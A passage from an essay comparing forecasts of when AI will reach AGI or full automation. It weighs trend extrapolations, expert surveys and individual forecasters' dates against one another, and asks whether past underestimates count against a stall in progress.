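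They reached these dates partly by extending recent trends, most of which pointed to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. This filtering is a sensible way to learn about speed, but it can only select from outcomes the model can generate. If no run includes a coding task that AI remains unable to do, the filtered forecast will assign that outcome zero probability, whatever the evidence.

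Other people who follow the evidence closely are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the trends are misleading. He compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He blames benchmarks made of tidy tasks that a computer can mark. If he is right, the group's dates are too early, but task length was still growing, so his data support a delay more than a stall.

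### Erdil's 2040

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, used to base a much later forecast on particular abilities. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he put the median date for American economic growth above 5 per cent a year at 2055 to 2060, citing slow progress in acting independently, common sense and routine physical tasks. He took evolution as a hint that some of these abilities are deeply complex. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, he was similarly cautious about automating all remote work, by which he meant "literally everything".

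By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. His forecasts cover different events, so the change is hard to measure exactly, but his estimate has clearly moved by a decade or more. AI agents now work on their own for hours, which greatly weakens one of his original reasons.

In their debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the fifth premise. Kokotajlo expects current limitations, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to "melt away" once AI has automated AI research. Erdil doubts that better AI would speed itself up for long with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. He gives that a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years.

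His doubts do not imply a stall. If we take the upper figure and treat full automation as the same event, his numbers imply a yearly chance of about 10 per cent until the end of 2028 and about 4 per cent from then until 2040. That would mean the early years carry an extra chance of a rapid feedback loop, and if it does not happen, AI keeps advancing by slower means.

### Why the forecasts differ

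Scott Alexander's forecast falls between the group's and the panel's. In June 2026 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he gives a 25 per cent chance to AGI arriving after 2045. He allows for very late dates because he still has some suspicion that he is wrong about everything, and because he respects smart people who expect slower change.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Chance |
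|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most panellists agree that affordable AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 20 per cent by 2039, 40 by 2050 |
| Alexander | AI is intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | June 2026 | 25 per cent by 2027, 50 by 2034, 75 by 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
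| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | 50 per cent by 2040 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Alexander's standard is looser than the panel's, and Erdil's, full automation, may be the strictest. But Lifland and colleagues set a standard for cognitive work at least as demanding as the panel's, and their dates are decades earlier.

News since the survey could explain some of the gap between Lifland's forecast and the panel's, but not most of it. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, AI's most famous mathematical proofs and METR's assessment, but Lifland already expected an automated coder by mid-2030 when the panel's experts were choosing 2050 for AGI. The panel also changes its mind slowly. Experts who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025, and again nine months later, raised their average by only 0.2 points.

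None of these forecasters can see everything the AI companies know, although Erdil and some of the panel's experts work at such companies, and the AI Futures Project relied heavily on what METR learned at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

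The most useful inside information for predicting a stall would be a record of failed attempts. A company that had spent two years trying and failing to give its models lasting memory would have little reason to announce it, so outsiders would underestimate the chance that part of the problem resists effort. But companies also keep successes secret for a while, as OpenAI did with o3, so outsiders can also overestimate that chance.

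### Whether past underestimates count against a stall

Forecasters have repeatedly expected too little from AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year, and AI did this in the first year.

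Another forecast proved too low even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 33 per cent on a test of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The test then had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five, but the experts had expected this to take five years. The institute had earlier found that forecasts for tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading were also too low.

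Forecasts of AGI based on computing power also look late now. Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, had a median date of 2053. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2023 update by Tom Davidson moved the median to 2043, and even that now seems late.

The errors go in both directions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the *AI 2027* team judged progress to be running at about two thirds of the speed in their scenario. By August they had raised their estimate to 70 to 90 per cent of that speed, and in November they calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. It would have been a mistake to treat the February figure as the start of a stall.

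Most of these surprises concern abilities on which AI was already improving. They are strong evidence against slow progress on those abilities, but a forecaster who was too pessimistic about mathematics and programming could still be right that lasting memory is not improving. The surprises count against a stall mainly indirectly. Faster progress in programming and mathematics means more AI effort for whatever is missing, which weakens the fifth premise. Experts have also been poor judges of what is hard for AI, so their opinion that a component will resist effort deserves less weight. Both the experts in Hanson's survey and Erdil in his earlier forecasts named as hard some abilities that have since advanced.

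The distinction affects how the panel's forecast should change if progress is faster than its experts expect. Suppose they are right about everything except speed, and any AGI that arrives this century takes half the time they expect. The chance of AGI would then be 40 per cent by 2038 and 60 per cent by about 2046, but the chance of none before 2100 would still be 20 per cent. If much of that 20 per cent reflects progress too slow to reach AGI by 2100, it should shrink as well, but if it reflects a ban or a component that no available method can solve, faster progress elsewhere would be a much weaker reason to change it.

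A survey could separate these cases by asking two more questions. Panellists could estimate the chance that, in 2035, an AI with six months' experience of a job will still be no better at it than an identical copy without that experience. They could then estimate the chance of AGI by 2050 if that happens. The first estimate would show how likely they think it is that AI will remain unable to learn on the job, and the second how much they think AGI depends on that ability.
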